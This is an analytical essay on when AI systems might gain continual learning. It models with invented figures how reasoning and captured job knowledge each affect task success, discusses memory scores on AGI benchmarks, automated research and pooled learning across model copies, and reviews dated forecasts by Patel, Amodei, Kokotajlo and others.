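Some invented numbers show why people who agree about how well models reason can disagree about how useful they will be. Suppose an office has 100 tasks. Sixty need only a prompt, and forty also need knowledge gained on the job. Let r be the chance that the model reasons correctly when it has the information it needs, and k the share of the job knowledge that the system has captured and can use. If a task always fails when its job knowledge is missing, the expected number of successes is

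S = 60r + 40kr = r(60 + 40k)

| | Reasoning, r | Knowledge captured, k | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 25% | 63 |
| Better reasoning | 99% | 25% | 69 |
| Better capture | 90% | 80% | 83 |

Better reasoning removes nine-tenths of the reasoning errors but adds only six tasks, while better capture adds twenty. This is mainly because capture starts so low. At the starting point, one percentage point of reasoning adds 0.70 tasks and one point of capture adds only 0.36, but reasoning rises by 9 points and capture by 55. For a weaker model that starts with reasoning at 50%, the same formula gives an increase from 35 tasks to about 67 if reasoning rises to 95%, but only to 46 if capture rises to 80%. Improving reasoning probably helped more a few years ago, even if it no longer does.

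Which improvement helps more also depends on the share of tasks that need job knowledge. The same improvements in r and k help equally when 16 of the 100 tasks need it. When fewer do, better reasoning helps more.

The formula also assumes that a model can't work out the missing knowledge, and Patel and Amodei disagree about this. Suppose the model can search files or ask colleagues to recover half of whatever the system failed to capture. The starting score is then about 77. Better reasoning raises it to 84 and better capture raises it to 86, so the two improvements have nearly equal effects. If better reasoning also lets the model recover 70% of the missing knowledge instead of half, it raises the score to 90. Amodei's position is reasonable for offices where the model can recover this much, and Patel's is reasonable for offices where the files don't contain the answer and nobody has time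 to give it.

A job is also harder to automate than its separate tasks. Suppose a piece of work consists of ten tasks in the same proportions, six that need only a prompt and four that need job knowledge, and all ten have to succeed without anyone correcting them. The chance of finishing is

r⁶ × (kr)⁴

or about 0.14% at the starting point. Better reasoning raises it to 0.35%, and better capture to 14%. With both, it is 37%. Real mistakes aren't independent, and people do correct them, so these figures exaggerate the problem. But they show how a model could do most tasks in an office and still replace hardly anyone there, which is what Patel expects without continual learning.

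### Memory in *A Definition of AGI*

The clearest attempt to measure missing memory is by Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%. Both scored zero out of ten for long-term memory storage, which has four points for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. In one sample task, the model must format a balance sheet to a new standard discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and suggest that an adapter that keeps adjusting might provide it.

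Because the total is a sum, a system with no memory storage and perfect scores in everything else would get 90%. That seems too generous if the missing ability affects nearly every job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with methods that include the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. For example, GPT-5's scores for retrieving stored knowledge are 67% for fluency and zero for avoiding invented facts. The ordinary average is 33.5%, but the geometric mean is 0.1%, which is above zero evidently because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny number.

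The geometric mean has the opposite fault, because it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored one point out of ten for memory storage, its total would have risen from 57% to 58%, but the geometric mean of its ten scores would have risen from zero to about 49%. Neither figure reliably measures how much the lack of memory limits a model's usefulness at work.

In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model's score would depend heavily on the rules. ChatGPT or Claude with memory turned on could probably answer some of the sample questions about last weekend's film or yesterday's conversation, but a strict examiner might still give it a zero because Hendrycks and colleagues count such methods as workarounds.

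Adam Khoja, one of their co-authors, has used the same scale in a forecast with dates. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system can't reach 95% without at least five of the ten points for memory storage, so the forecast implies at least a 50% chance of substantial progress on memory by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. Half marks on these tests would still be much less than learning a job as a person does. Khoja and Hiscott expect most of the remaining gaps to need only ordinary research and engineering.

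### AI that does the research

Automated AI research might bring continual learning sooner than past progress suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, made this argument in a comment on Patel's first essay. He gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be better than any human programmer by then. He thought this would speed up progress in algorithms, so that a method that might otherwise arrive in 2032 would come within the same year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly predicts that AI researchers will design a method that learns from far fewer examples, so that companies wouldn't need millions of recorded attempts at every job.

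Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. But researchers don't need to have an ability themselves to build it into a machine, and a group of agents can keep its experiments, code and failures in files. They can also test whether a method works. The difficulty is more likely to be judgment. People who spend years on a problem learn which ideas are worth trying, and some of that knowledge may be as hard to write down as how to play the saxophone.

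OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed without help rose from an estimated 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This rapid progress didn't require weights that change during use. However, a researcher had already defined each task and decided it was worth doing. Discovering a new way of learning would take many such decisions over months.

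Forecasts also depend on how much AI speeds up research. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models made work at Anthropic 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months before. If continual learning is six years away at the ordinary pace, a steady 20% speed-up would bring it to five years. Reaching it by the end of 2028 would take a threefold speed-up. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, that share would have to be work that now takes up two-thirds of research time. Waiting for experiments could easily take more than the remaining third, unless AI also finds ways to run fewer or smaller ones.

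So Kokotajlo's route is possible, and the doubling in OpenAI's figures makes it more credible than it was in 2025. It still requires a much larger effect on the pace of research than Amodei reported in February.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Progress might also be sudden after continual learning arrives. A person can pass on only some of what they learn in a job, but a company could combine the experience of every copy of its model. Ten thousand copies working ordinary hours would together gain 10,000 years of work experience in a year. In his first essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagined one AI learning almost every job in the economy at once, and thought it might become superintelligent without any further improvement in algorithms.

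Much of that experience would be the same. If a copy has probability p of meeting a particular lesson in a month, the chance that at least one of n copies meets it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one copy in 1,000 meets a lesson, a thousand copies have a 63% chance of finding it, and ten thousand are almost certain to. If only one in a million meets it, ten thousand copies have a 1% chance. The early copies find the common lessons, and additional copies mostly find rare ones. Patel made a similar point in December 2025, when he no longer expected the first company with continual learning to get far ahead of its rivals. He thought that early versions would be weak, that rivals would copy them, and that the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others had missed.

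Combining what the copies have learned is also difficult, because pooling suits general skills better than local facts such as one shop's refund rule. Cursor already retrains Composer on the pooled reactions of many users, and the published gains were only a few per cent. Composer learns from rather simple signals, so this doesn't prove that pooling is always weak, but it is a less dramatic start than Patel's first essay might suggest.

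Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon. A model that could learn from as few examples as a person, with the same amount of computation, could fit about 3,300 lifetimes of learning into one such run and would quickly become superhuman. If it needed far more computation than a brain to learn each lesson, it would improve more slowly. Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before models can learn from as few examples as the best human learners.

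Running separate models is expensive too. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel estimated that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it writes more than 2,400 answers at once. A customer who used a private copy of all the weights for one answer at a time might need over 100 times as much computation per answer. Large firms could send their own versions enough requests to run efficiently, but a bookshop would need a small adapter or would have to share a model with other customers.

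The same essay emphasizes the leading company's advantages more than Patel's December essay did. A better model attracts more work, and with continual learning that work would improve it further. Companies would also want to release models early. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, and in Patel's scenario it would have lost four months of experience by waiting. Customers would find it harder to leave because switching models would be like dismissing an employee who knew the business. These effects could let one company pull ahead even if it learned less from each additional copy.

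Either effect would make past trends a poor guide. METR's time horizons, for example, come from models that start each task fresh, so they couldn't show how fast a model would improve once it began learning from its own work.

### How the dated forecasts have fared

Most of the forecasts are still open in early December 2026:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | A satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
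| Patel, December 2025 | A release in 2026 that its developer calls continual learning | Partly right at best |
| *When Memories Get Good* | Notes and long contexts become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 | Broadly right so far |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A good chance of solving it within a year or two | Open until February 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | About even odds of an AI as good as a video editor with six months' experience within one to three years | Open until February 2029 |
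| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Khoja, October 2025 | A 50% chance of an AGI score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of doing a business's taxes by 2028 and learning any office job by 2032 | Open |

Douglas's forecast has less than a month left to come true, and nothing public comes close to a model that learns a job as a person does. Pathways AI still described continual learning in 2026 as putting text files into the context, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still work that way. A company might have a better method that it hasn't announced, and someone who counts good notes as a satisfying solution could say Douglas was right.

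Patel's prediction of an early version is harder to judge. The dreaming jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic and Cursor's frequent updates to Composer count as progress, but dreaming doesn't change the model's weights, and Composer learns little from any one user. Cursor's schedule is in one respect ahead of *AI 2027*, in which companies don't move from weekly to daily fine-tuning on experience from work until early 2027.

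AGI forecasts often implicitly include continual learning. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in the second half of 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years. In April he had listed continual learning among the problems researchers still had to solve, so he presumably expects a solution by 2028 or 2029. He has also proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Kanchwala calls this the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Passing would take extraordinary reasoning, but a model with frozen weights might do it and still not retain what it was told in earlier conversations.

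Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, gives 50% odds of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (September 2026). Because he specifies "minimal" AGI, it is less clear how much learning he requires.

Such opinions are weak evidence about when continual learning will arrive, partly because people mean different things by the same words. In the same month that Legg said it was too early to declare AGI, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test.

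The estimates also change quickly. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and two to three years away a few months later. Agents improved a lot in that time, so he had reason to change his mind, but a forecast that can shrink by several years within a year should have wide error margins. He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments and economists to pay attention.

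Many of the forecasters have a stake in the answer. Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells frozen models with memory, and Sutton and Javed founded a company to replace such models. Patel sells no such product, but he generalises from his experience editing a podcast. The forecasts aren't independent either, since several of the forecasters have debated the question with one another. People inside AI companies may know of unpublished results, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but Douglas had that advantage too.

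There is also almost no record to judge them by. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An even-odds forecast, like Patel's best-known prediction, gets 0.25 either way, so even in 2032 its score will be very little help in judging how good a forecaster he is.
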